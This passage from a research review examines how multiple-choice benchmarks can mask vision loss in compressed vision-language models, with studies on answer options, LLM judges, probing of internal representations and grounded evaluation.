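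The same experimental design would still work. Researchers could test the model before and after the change on a general benchmark, a reading test and a location test, using the same pictures for all three if possible. Comparing a large model with a small one is less informative. Peng and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B did better than InternVL3-1B on almost every benchmark after both had lost 88.9% of their tokens, but the two models were trained separately, so the difference between them doesn't show what either one lost.

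## What happens to scores when the answer options are taken away?

Removing the answer options often lowers a model's score by 20 points or more on the same questions about the same pictures or videos. Part of the drop comes from losing the chance to guess, and part from the difficulty of grading free answers. Neither is a loss of vision, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much lost vision a multiple-choice test can hide.

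### Six video benchmarks with and without options

Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that accepts video, on six benchmarks, giving it the same frames with and without the answer options. Two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, judged the open-ended replies by rating each from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. A reply counted as correct if it scored at least 80, which the judges' instructions describe as "mostly correct".

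| Benchmark | Chance | Options, no video | Options and video | Open-ended, Claude judge | Open-ended, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
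| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% |

Without the video, the model kept an average of 29% of its above-chance accuracy, but the share ranged from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema.

In some questions, the wording reveals the answer. One EgoSchema question asks which two materials a person uses to stir paint, and only one option names two. Others need only general knowledge, such as an LVBench question about which floor the Shibuya Sky observation deck in Tokyo is on. Piercy and colleagues also tried five simple rules that involve no AI, such as picking the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each benchmark beat chance by 3 to 10 points. Shuffling the options or replacing their letters with numbers changed Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

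Without options, accuracy on LVBench fell from 84.1% to 63.8% or 56.0%, depending on the judge. By the formula from the first section, a model that knows the answer to 63.8% of the questions and picks at random among four options for the rest should score about 73% with options. If it knows only 56.0%, the other judge's figure, it should score 67%. Random guessing therefore accounts for only 9 to 11 points of the 20-to-28-point drop. Either the options also help in some other way, or the judges reject correct answers.

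### Matching free answers to the options

To find out how much of the gap came from wording, Piercy and colleagues had another language model match each free answer to an option. They gave this model the question, the answer and the options, but not the video. It chose the option closest in meaning, or none if none fitted. If the free answers were right but worded differently from the key, the matched score should equal the multiple-choice score.

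On EgoSchema, the Claude judge accepted only 22.6% of the free answers, but the matcher assigned 73.9% of them to the correct option, which closes 88% of the gap. EgoSchema's options are full sentences that summarize an activity, so a free answer can easily leave out something the judge expects. On LVBench, the matched score was 67.7%, which closes only a fifth of the gap.

The matched score can overstate or understate what the model knew. A vague reply can match the correct option only because the wrong options are even further from it. On the other hand, a reply that matches no option counts as wrong, while a model taking the ordinary test can still guess. On LVBench, 12.6% of the replies matched no option. Random guesses on those would add about 3 points, which would still leave the score 13 points below the multiple-choice result.

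### Revealing the options after the search

Answer options could also help a model look in the right places. This matters most for video agents, which search a long video over many steps by calling tools, for example to find a clip or inspect a frame. An agent asked which instrument is on stage can search for a harp, a bass, a drum kit and a piano if those are the options. Its higher score with options would then partly reflect better use of the video.

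Piercy and colleagues tested this with a method they call Option-Delayed Replay:

1. The agent works on the question without options, and the researchers record every step, including what its tools returned.
2. They restore this record either at the halfway point or after the last step of the search.
3. They add the answer options.
4. From the halfway point, the agent can go on searching with the options in view. After the last step, it can only choose an option.

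They ran three agents on the six benchmarks. Deep Video Discovery works largely from captions of the video, Active Video Perception inspects the video itself in several rounds, and Gaia is a proprietary system. The table shows Gaia's results.

| Benchmark | Options from the start | Open-ended, Claude judge | Free answers matched to options | Options halfway | Options after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
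| NExT-QA | 85.5% | 55.5% | 78.4% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% | 18.2% | 72.8% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| LVBench | 82.3% | 58.7% | 67.8% | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| QBench-Video | 68.3% | 51.6% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Perception Test | 80.6% | 64.1% | 73.6% | 81.1% | 78.9% |
| Video-MME v2 | 67.8% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

When the options were revealed only after the search, the score was within 3.4 points of the normal multiple-choice score in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. It was higher than the matched score in 17 of the 18, although both start from the same search without options. Resuming a recorded search without revealing options made no systematic difference, so the improvement doesn't come from the replay itself.

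Most of the advantage of multiple choice therefore arises when the agent chooses its answer, and the options do little to improve the search. Seeing the options halfway did shift the agent's next steps toward searching for clips (from 4.0% to 10.1% of steps) and away from inspecting frames (from 76.2% to 70.2%), but the agent did not stop earlier or look at different parts of the video. For Deep Video Discovery, revealing the options halfway instead of at the start raised the score on NExT-QA by 1.5 points and lowered it on QBench-Video by 3.0.

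Gaia can still guess at the last step. It scored 38.3% on LVBench without any video. If it knew the answers to the 58.7% of questions where the Claude judge accepted its open-ended answer, and guessed the rest with the same 38.3% accuracy, it would score about 74.5%. Guessing would then account for roughly three quarters of the improvement from open-ended answers to replay. This estimate is rough because the questions it failed to answer without options may be harder to guess than average.

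The remaining improvement could also come from guessing, or it could come from the video. At the last step, the agent still has the whole record of its search, so an option may lead it to use a detail it found but left out of its free answer. Replay cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a choice based on that record.

Piercy and colleagues also report that replay recovered 79 to 100% of the gap between Gaia's open-ended and multiple-choice scores. That range is less reliable than the 3.4 points because it depends on how strictly the judge grades, whereas comparing replay with ordinary multiple choice requires no judge. If a rating of 50 is enough to pass, the lower end falls to 33%.

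The timing of the options mattered more in a study of text-only models. Piercy and colleagues report that Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores exceeded free-answer scores only when the models saw the options before reasoning. These models had no video to search, so the result is about how they reason towards an answer and doesn't contradict the finding about video search.

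### Benchmarks converted to open-ended questions

For *VideoEval-Pro*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2025) converted multiple-choice questions from four long-video benchmarks into open-ended ones. They began with 5,562 questions and kept only those with videos longer than ten minutes and options averaging at most five words. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove questions that make no sense without their options, and questions that it could answer both with and without the options from one randomly chosen frame. This left 1,289 questions about 465 videos, with answers averaging 2.1 words. GPT-4o judged the replies.

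All 21 models did worse without answer options. GPT-4.1, the best of them, fell from 64.0% to 40.8%. The drops ranged from 15.8 to 26.0 points, and only four models lost more than 25 points. The paper's headline claim that scores drop by more than 25% is true of every model only if the drop is measured as a share of the original score.

One question was about what is at a war memorial in Toronto. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly chose "Thousands of Canadian flags" when it was given options, but without them it replied that the video showed scenes from a film and not the memorial. The correct choice was probably a guess from general knowledge.

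GPT-4.1's results also show that the benefit from options depends on the type of question. The third column of the table below adds the expected gain from random guessing among four options to the open-ended score. Some questions have five or six options, so the column slightly overstates this gain.

| Type of question | Open-ended | Open-ended plus random guessing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
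| Perception in a short part of the video | 47.2% | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Reasoning about a short part of the video | 29.9% | 47.4% | 68.7% |
| Counting across the video | 28.1% | 46.1% | 38.0% |
| Understanding the whole story | 34.5% | 50.9% | 59.5% |

GPT-4.1 seems equally good at perception and reasoning when it is given answer options, but without them it scores 17 points lower on reasoning than on perception. Multiple choice hid this large difference between the two abilities, though it is unclear whether the difference lies in vision. The options for the reasoning questions may contain better clues, or the answers to those questions may be harder to grade.

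Counting questions are different because a number leaves little room for disagreement about wording, and a list of numbers offers few clues. On these questions, answer options raised GPT-4.1's score by less than random guessing alone should have. There are only about 120 counting questions, so the shortfall may be partly chance. It could also arise because the wrong options are close to the right number, so a model that miscounts slightly picks one of them.

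The drop is larger in the main comparison on still images. *DatBench* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, and tested 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. A language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct option. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. If the models had guessed at random among four options on every question they got wrong without them, their accuracy would have risen from 40.53% to only about 55%, so guessing explains about 15 of the 37 points.

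Joshi and colleagues conclude that multiple choice inflates weak models' scores most, because scores with and without options were closer together for models that scored above 80% with options. But this difference between strong and weak models can't be very large at the top, because the model with the highest multiple-choice score still lost nearly 35 points without options, almost as much as the average model.

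### Questions that depend on their options

Deleting the answer options can change the question. "Which of the following animals appears in the video?" has no clear meaning without a list, and "What is this video about?" has many correct answers. Joshi and colleagues left two benchmarks, MMBench and MME-RealWorld, in their original format because the options often indicate what kind of answer to give. Some of the counting questions are also about very large crowds. With options, these questions test whether the model can tell tens of people from hundreds, but without options they require an exact count that even a careful viewer might get wrong.

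The puzzles in LogicVista can't be converted to open-ended questions, because the options are pictures and the model has to choose the next one in a sequence. Converted benchmarks therefore tend to contain questions with short, factual answers. Their scores don't represent all the questions in the original benchmarks, and a comparison between the two formats is fair only if it uses the same questions.

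### Judges and answer keys

Even a clear question can have several acceptable answers. *CG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of long videos, gives its judge frames from the video when the text alone is not enough to grade a reply. *LongVQUBench* (2026), which tests whether models can assess the quality of long videos, scores relevance and completeness separately, so a correct but partial answer earns some credit. The paper still describes varied wording and partial answers as obstacles to reliable grading.

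The size of the gap depends on how partly correct answers are counted, because they are common. In the study by Piercy and colleagues, the judges typically gave about 80% of replies a rating other than 0 or 100. Averaged over all systems, benchmarks and judges, multiple-choice scores were 13.0 points higher than open-ended scores when the cut-off for a correct answer was a rating of 50, 29.1 points higher when it was 80, and 42.2 points higher when it was 90. The researchers chose 80 in advance, which is good practice, but no cut-off is obviously correct.

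The two judges' scores differed by up to 11.9 points. Random variation in the grading does not explain this gap, because the standard deviation was at most 0.65 points when the researchers repeated the scoring three times. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still be too strict or too lenient.

Judges also follow different rules. In *VideoEval-Pro*, a reply that says "possibly" or "I think" counts as wrong. The judge for *VirtueBench* (2026), another benchmark of long videos, has instructions to ignore such phrases. A model that became less sure of what it saw and started hedging could therefore lose many points on *VideoEval-Pro* and none on *VirtueBench*, even if its answers were otherwise the same.

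Refusals cause a similar problem. Many models can process only a sample of a video's frames, and the sample may miss the moment the question is about. If it does, a model that replies that it can't tell gets no credit, while one that guesses may be right. *VirtueBench* therefore checks by hand what each sample of frames shows. If the frames don't contain the answer, the correct reply is that there is not enough information.

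The answer key can be wrong as well. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators check all 1,549 LVBench questions. The annotators excluded 19 as unanswerable and changed the text of the correct answer for 313 (20.5%) of the rest. With the corrected key, Gemini's multiple-choice score rose by 0.8 points and its matched score by 2.5. Faulty options can also make multiple-choice scores too low. One LVBench question listed the right answer twice, in identical words, but the key accepted only one of the two letters.

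A biased judge is less of a problem when measuring a loss of vision, because much of its bias cancels out if it is equally strict before and after a change to the model. The bias won't cancel if the change also makes the model's answers shorter, vaguer or more cautious, so researchers would have to check samples by hand.

### When multiple choice understates a model

Answer options don't always raise a score, and some models do far worse when the option labels take an unfamiliar form. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) explain why in the latest version of *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*. They combined four kinds of label (capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals) with four kinds of punctuation after or around the label and three ways of separating the options. They tested the resulting 48 formats, which all had the same meaning,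 on seven models and five image benchmarks. They also rotated the options so that a preference for one position couldn't explain the results.

Much of the trouble comes from how the software splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads. Some models receive "(A)" as the two tokens "(A" and ")", so the separate token "A" that they have to reply with never appears in their input. In formats with this problem, accuracy averaged 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL had similar merged tokens but didn't lose accuracy, and Gemma-3 always received the letter as a separate token.

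These differences can make the standard score far too low. On A-OKVQA, the benchmark of everyday scenes, Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the standard format with the one each model had done best with on a different benchmark. LLaVA-1.5 gained about 60 points, LLaVA-OneVision 49 and Qwen2-VL 41. The pictures and questions were the same, so the models had evidently seen much more than their original scores suggested.

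Newer models' scores vary less. On V\*Bench, a test of small details in large images, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% across the 48 formats. Changing the format between two tests can still hide or mimic a small loss of vision. The format can also change which of two models scores higher. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better than its 7-billion-parameter version on average, but the smaller model scored higher in 7 of the 48 formats.

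### Changes in the ranking of models

If every model lost 20 points when the options were removed, the scores would fall but the ranking would stay the same. Researchers often compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Rosenthal and colleagues ranked their seven models by multiple-choice score and again by open-ended score. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.67 on V\*Bench and 0.52 on HRBench-4K, which both use high-resolution images, and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so each pair that changes order moves tau by almost 0.1. The label problem was also worst on A-OKVQA, which may explain part of its very low tau.

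In the results of Ma, Ren and colleagues, models mostly keep their ranking when the answer options are removed. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 models, 194 stay in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.85. The paper stresses that higher multiple-choice scores don't lead to higher open-ended scores, and some pairs do reverse. For example, InternVL3 beat Qwen2.5-VL by 48.4% to 46.9% with options and lost by 24.7% to 27.7% without them. Most of the reversals involve models with similar scores.

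Rankings are much less stable when the models are close in ability. *VirtueBench* reports scores with and without answer options for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each given 64 frames per video. On the MLVU benchmark, InternVideo2.5 came first with options, at 75.8%, and fifth without them, at 26.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from fourth to first. Tau between the two rankings is between 0.07 and 0.28 on the three benchmarks with both formats. *VirtueBench* suggests that some models may lose points for honest refusals while others gain them by guessing, so the open-ended ranking doesn't necessarily reflect the models' visual ability either.

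### Lower scores and larger losses

A model's open-ended score can be far below its multiple-choice score without any loss of vision, because both scores come from the same model at the same time. Masking depends on how much each score falls when vision gets worse. If a model guesses randomly among four options when it doesn't know the answer, a loss of vision that lowers its open-ended score by 10 points lowers its multiple-choice score by 7.5, regardless of how far apart the two scores were at the start.

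Scores on open-ended tests can also be so low that they have little room to fall. The six models tested in *VirtueBench* scored only 13 to 17% on the open-ended version of LVBench.

Ma, Ren and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by varying the number of frames they gave to five models. With a single frame, the models scored around 45 to 50% on the multiple-choice Video-MME but only about 10% on the open-ended *VideoEval-Pro*. As the number of frames rose to 512, scores on *VideoEval-Pro* kept improving, while those on Video-MME levelled off or dropped after 256. Missing visual input thus affected scores much more on the open-ended benchmark.

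*VideoEval-Pro* removed the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from one frame, so this selection, as well as the format, partly explains its low single-frame score. Most of its questions also come from benchmarks other than Video-MME. Running the same questions in both formats at each number of frames would show how much of the difference comes from the options.

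## When open answers get worse, has the model stopped seeing or only stopped producing the answer?

A drop in a model's open-ended score does not by itself show that the model sees less, because compression may have damaged only the language model that writes the answer. In that case, the steady multiple-choice score would be the better measure of the model's vision.

Comparing open-ended and multiple-choice scores can't show whether a model has stopped seeing the answer or only stopped producing it. Suppose a model at first sees the answer to 80% of the questions and always reports what it sees. On the other 20%, it scores zero without options and guesses at random when given four.

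| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 85% |
| Sees as much, but writes down only three quarters of it | 60% | 85% |
| Sees the answer to only 60%, and guesses the rest at random | 60% | 70% |
| Sees the answer to only 60%, but guesses 90% of the newly lost items from the options | 60% | 83% |

Damage to answer production and a well-masked loss of vision give almost the same pair of scores.

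### The same questions before and after pruning

The best evidence that answer production can fail on its own comes from language models that take no images. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method WANDA to remove half of Qwen3-8B's weights. They tested the model before and after pruning on 200 questions in each of nine languages. Every prompt included a passage, which served roughly the same purpose as the picture in visual question answering.

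The researchers asked the same questions in three formats. In open generation, the model wrote an answer without seeing any options. In the second format, it saw the right answer and three distractors but still wrote its reply. In multiple-choice scoring, it wrote nothing, and the researchers counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer.

The formats start from very different accuracies, so Wen and colleagues divided each format's drop by its starting accuracy above chance. The relative drop was 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 with the candidates shown and 0.05 for multiple-choice scoring. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points above chance.

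They then looked only at questions that the original model had answered correctly in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. After pruning, the model was right only in multiple-choice form on 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It got few questions wrong in both forms. The English figure probably includes some ordinary fluctuation, because open-ended accuracy across all English questions fell by only 1.1 points. The pruned model must have gained some correct answers while losing others, and this sample can only show the losses because the original model got every question in it right.

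When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". In the pruned model, the first token of the correct answer was still the third most likely, and the model chose the correct option in the multiple-choice version. Wen and colleagues present this as a case where pruning made the correct answer less likely but did not remove it.

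The example is less clear than they suggest, because 1427 is in the 15th century. The grader checked whether the reply contained the reference answer, so it marked a vaguer answer as wrong. A model that had lost the exact year could still have picked 1427 from a list if no other option fell in that century. Similarly, a model that had lost the detail in a picture could pick the right option from a coarse visual cue.

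Wen and colleagues partly tested whether easy distractors explain this result by replacing them with the three other answers spelled most like the correct one. Multiple-choice accuracy then fell from 85.0% to 82.1% after pruning, about the same drop as with the original distractors. The share of questions that the model could still answer after pruning only in multiple-choice form also hardly changed (26.5% against 27.2%). Similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning, but easy distractors don't seem to explain the result. Merely listing candidates doesn't seem to explain it either, since open-ended accuracy was 46.9% without candidates, 42.2% with only wrong candidates and 75.8% when the list included the right one.

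The stronger evidence that pruning only makes the correct answer less likely comes from the token probabilities. For questions that the pruned model still answered correctly only in multiple-choice form, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. A model that always writes its most likely token will miss such an answer, but one that samples may find it. Pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always took the top token, but the share of questions with a correct answer in at least one of ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This second measure shows whether the model can produce a correct answer, not how useful it is, because someone still has to know which sample is right.

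A single worked example in the prompt also cut the gap between the original and pruned models, from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. But some answers were lost. Sampling recovered only 12% of the failed answers in Bengali and Telugu, compared with 59% in Swahili, and pruning lowered the scores of the smaller Qwen3 models at least as much in multiple choice as in open generation.

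*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the difference between formats. Multiple choice depends on the relative order of a few option tokens at one step, whereas a written answer depends on the whole vocabulary at every step, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. Removing eight attention layers from Mistral-7B changed its multiple-choice average from 69.3 to 69.8 but lowered its average on generation tasks from 22.3 to 13.2. The multiple-choice and generation averages come from different questions, so the paired test is better evidence.

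### Pruned models with pictures

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, which would prune a vision-language model and ask the same questions about the same pictures in both formats. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*. They pruned only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The table shows Mini-InternVL-Chat-4B before and after they removed enough layers to shrink it by 15%, with no retraining.

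| Benchmark | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Multiple choice | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| AI2D | Multiple choice | 76.9 | 70.2 |
| POPE | Yes/no | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| GQA | Free answers | 62.6 | 52.4 |
| DocVQA | Free answers | 87.7 | 78.3 |
| MathVista | Free answers | 53.7 | 22.5 |

The encoder and projector did not change, so the language model received identical visual tokens before and after. Open-ended scores can therefore fall sharply even when those tokens lose no detail. But the benchmarks differ in more than format. MathVista requires several steps of reasoning, and AI2D fell by nearly seven points even though it is multiple choice.

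The language model may also have become worse at reading the visual tokens, which is a separate problem from being unable to write an answer. To distinguish the two, Huang and colleagues ran the benchmarks with and without images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, after removing parts within each layer to shrink the model by 15%. The average score fell from 53.70 to 48.80 with images and from 40.30 to 38.87 without them. These are losses of 9.1% and 3.5%, although the paper gives the second as 1.07%. The gain from having images fell from 13.4 points to 9.9, which general damage to answer-writing would not easily explain.

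When Huang and colleagues retrained only the projector, all three of their models recovered more than 95% of their original performance at this level of pruning. They conclude that mild pruning mainly disrupts the match between the visual tokens and the language model. That is plausible, but the projector was trained on questions with answers, so it may also have learned to steer the language model towards the expected kind of reply.

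Milder compression may cause neither problem. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) stored LLaVA-1.5-7B's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and only 265 of 9,000 POPE answers changed. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 24.0% to 24.6%, a difference well within chance. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" shifted slightly towards its value when an average token replaced every visual token. This is poor evidence that the model relied less on the picture, because the shift mostly disappeared or reversed when the comparison was a plain grey image.

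### Reading the detail from inside the model

Researchers can test what visual information a model holds, without relying on its written answer, by training small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's replies with the results of probes trained on the output of the encoder, the projector and the language model. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chance accuracy is 25% for counting and position, and about 7% for breeds and species.

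| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Relative position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

On breeds and species, the visual tokens contained far more information than the replies reflected. The prompts listed the possible answers, so the failure is not limited to open-ended questions. A probe on the language model's output did almost as badly as the replies, which suggests that the problem starts before the model words its answer. InstructBLIP's problem is more clearly in producing the answer. On one set of common objects, a probe on its language model's output scored 95.0%, but its replies scored only 70.0%.

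A probe also has an advantage over the model because it trains on labelled examples of the task. A probe that scores 92% shows that the encoder's output differs between breeds, but the language model may never have learned which name goes with which pattern. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) similarly found that models use visual detail much better when they can attach a familiar name to it, even when their internal activity contains the information the task requires.

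Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for the poor results on position. Their figures make this doubtful, because the model's replies were more accurate than the encoder probe, and a text-only model scored only 25.6% on the same task. The language model must have obtained the extra information from the visual tokens. The probe probably missed it because it was trained on the average of each picture's tokens, and averaging discards much of the information about where things are. A low score can therefore result from an unsuitable probe or, in open-ended tests, an unsuitable grader.

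In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) try to allow for imperfect probes. They studied errors about the colour, material or shape of objects. Their method converts each visual token into a ranking of words and checks whether the right word, such as "red", ranks above competing words in the area of the object. By this measure, the right information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

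A probe can also report information that isn't there, so they derived a lower limit:

share of errors with the information present ≥ 1 − (misses on the original pictures) / (misses on obscured pictures)

The probe misses when it finds no evidence for the right answer. Suppose the information is truly absent in a share a of the errors, and the probe misses in a share m of those cases. The probe then misses in at least a × m of all errors, so a is at most the total share of misses divided by m. Nobody can observe m directly, so Veikherman and colleagues estimate it by blurring or covering the relevant object. They assume that the probe misses at least as often when the information is truly absent as it does in these altered images. This gives lower limits on m of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

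The researchers told the probe where the object was, so these figures include errors in which the model looked in the wrong place. When they increased the model's attention to the object's location, they corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. This supports the probe's findings, but it also suggests that some of the errors occur because the model fails to find the object, not because it fails to write down the colour.

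The clearest sign that a model has failed only at producing the answer is that its last internal state before answering still contains the information it needed. *RepProbe* (2026) tests how well video models count repeated actions. A linear probe on the state that produces the first answer token recovered the count far more accurately than the model's own reply. The probe was no more powerful than the model's output layer, which is also linear, but it did have 1,000 labelled clips to learn from.

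*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which researchers corrupted a model's input and then restored part of its internal activity from an intact run. When the model was asked for a direction, its most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, although "center" was not one of the four valid answers. Among those four, the right one ranked first every time. The model would therefore have failed almost completely if graded on its free answers, but scored perfectly if graded on the probabilities of the four options. However, this state was created artificially and did not result from compressing a model.

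Multiple-choice scoring can fail in a similar way. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a prompt ends with "Let me think step by step" and the grader immediately reads the probabilities of the option letters. At that point the model is about to write an explanation, so those probabilities may not reflect the answer it would eventually give.

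### Information that is present but has no effect

A successful probe shows that information is available, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues did this with their pairs of normal and altered pictures, replacing Qwen2.5-VL-3B's state at one layer as it processed the normal picture with the state from the altered one. Replacements in the early and middle layers hardly moved the answer towards the altered count. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, mostly through that layer's attention step. They replaced the state only at the last token of the prompt, so earlier layers could still have passed on the count through other tokens.

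Probes can also rely on the wrong feature. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) warns that a probe trained to predict a model's counting errors from the encoder may detect crowded scenes, where errors are more common. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in chest X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Patients with the condition often have a chest drain, which is easier to see than the collapse. One model's probe score fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when the positive cases had no drain, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

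The same study suggests that a model can both see poorly and fail to report what it does see. In models that wrongly answered "no", probes still detected pneumothorax better than chance, but less well than in models that answered correctly, and the signal faded towards the output.

### Vision training that damages language

Like compression, the training that adds vision to a language model can harm its ability to produce answers. Developers usually build a vision-language model by training an existing language model further on pictures and text, and this can make it worse at following instructions. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, extracted the language models from six vision-language models and compared them with text-only counterparts. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as a required length or an exact phrase, the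 extracted models scored 1.8 to 18.7 points lower. In one kind of failure, a model that had to write "My answer is maybe" wrote only "My answer".

The losses were largest on tasks with strict output rules, while knowledge tests were largely unaffected. Further training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below its text-only counterpart by 9.6 points on IFEval and 14.3 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A version given further training on text alone matched the counterpart on IFEval and beat it by 5.5 points on GSM8K.

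Choi and colleagues link the damage to the attention sink, an early position in the input that receives much of a language model's attention. They suggest that the sink keeps the rest of the attention stable and that vision training disturbs the sink. The strength of the sink before vision training predicted how the six models ranked by loss, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But six models is a small sample, and the models also differ in their developers and training data. In a separate experiment, adding a component that seemed to protect the sink did not prevent the damage.

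In a smaller controlled run, vision training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on SEED-Bench, a visual benchmark, from 60.1 to 64.8, but the model lost some of its ability to follow instructions. A stricter grader of open answers could therefore record a decline in a model whose vision had improved. Choi and colleagues tested language abilities without pictures, so they did not measure how often this happens in visual question answering.

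### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for a steady multiple-choice score predict different results on other tests. The table assumes that the model's initial scores are high enough to fall substantially on every test, and that the probe works.

| What happened | Multiple choice | Open answers | Probe on the visual tokens | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail lost, but the questions never needed it | Steady | Steady | Falls | Falls if the lost detail includes position |
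| Detail lost, but the options make up for it | Steady | Fall | Falls | Falls if the lost detail includes position |
| Detail present, but the language model no longer reads it | Steady only if the options or coarse cues suffice | Fall | Steady | Usually falls |
| Detail present and read, but the model can't write the answer | Steady | Fall | Steady | Falls if the model has to write coordinates |

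The token-pruning results in which GQA scores hold steady but RefCOCO scores collapse fit the first row best. Part of that collapse came from wrong position numbers. Correcting them changed only the input to the language model, so a damaged ability to produce answers is unlikely to have caused that part.

A location test alone doesn't rule out a production failure, because most models report a box by writing its coordinates as text. Asking the model to choose between boxes already drawn on the picture would remove that step, but it would also bring back answer options. Another control is to replace the picture with a written description that contains the answer and ask the same open question. A model that can no longer write the answer should fail on both, while one that can no longer read its visual tokens should fail only on the picture.

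Researchers would have to probe the model before and after the same change that the scores compare. Most of the probe studies examined each model only once, so they could identify information that the model left unused but couldn't show that it had lost any. Researchers would also have to train a new probe after the change, because compression can rearrange a model's internal activity, and the old probe might then fail even though the detail is still there.

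## What do tests of visual evidence show that answer accuracy does not?

Answer accuracy gives a model the same credit whether it read the answer off the relevant part of the picture or got it some other way. Grounded evaluation also checks the visual evidence for the answer. Researchers can ask the model where the evidence is, or change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask about closely matched pictures and give credit only if the model gets all of them right.

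Suppose a woman in a ten-minute video drinks from a red cup between 4:00 and 4:20, and a different red cup stands in a sink between 7:10 and 7:30. When asked the colour of the cup she drinks from, a model answers "red" and gives 7:10 to 7:30 as its evidence.

| Test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | "Red" is correct | Pass |
| Location of the evidence | The model's interval and the true one don't overlap | Fail |
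| Turn the cup she drinks from blue | The model still answers "red" | Fail |
| Add a matched video in which she drinks from a blue cup and the red one is in the sink | The model answers "red" to both | Fail |

If the cup in the sink were the same one, the model's evidence would be good, but it would still fail the location test because the annotator marked only the drinking.

### Asking for the time or place

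Scores usually drop sharply when a model must also locate the evidence for its answer. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) reports that versions of the FrozenBiLM model answered up to 74.7% of questions correctly on NExT-GQA, a benchmark of questions about short videos, but at most 18.8% when they also had to identify the right part of the video. On *VideoZeroBench* (2026), a much harder test, the best model answered 24.8% of questions correctly, and 1.8% when it also had to find when and where the evidence appeared.

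A combined score has to check the answer and the location of the visual evidence together on each question. If a model gets 60% of the answers and 60% of the locations right, it could have both right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. *EG-VQA* (2026) therefore multiplies the two scores for each question before averaging.

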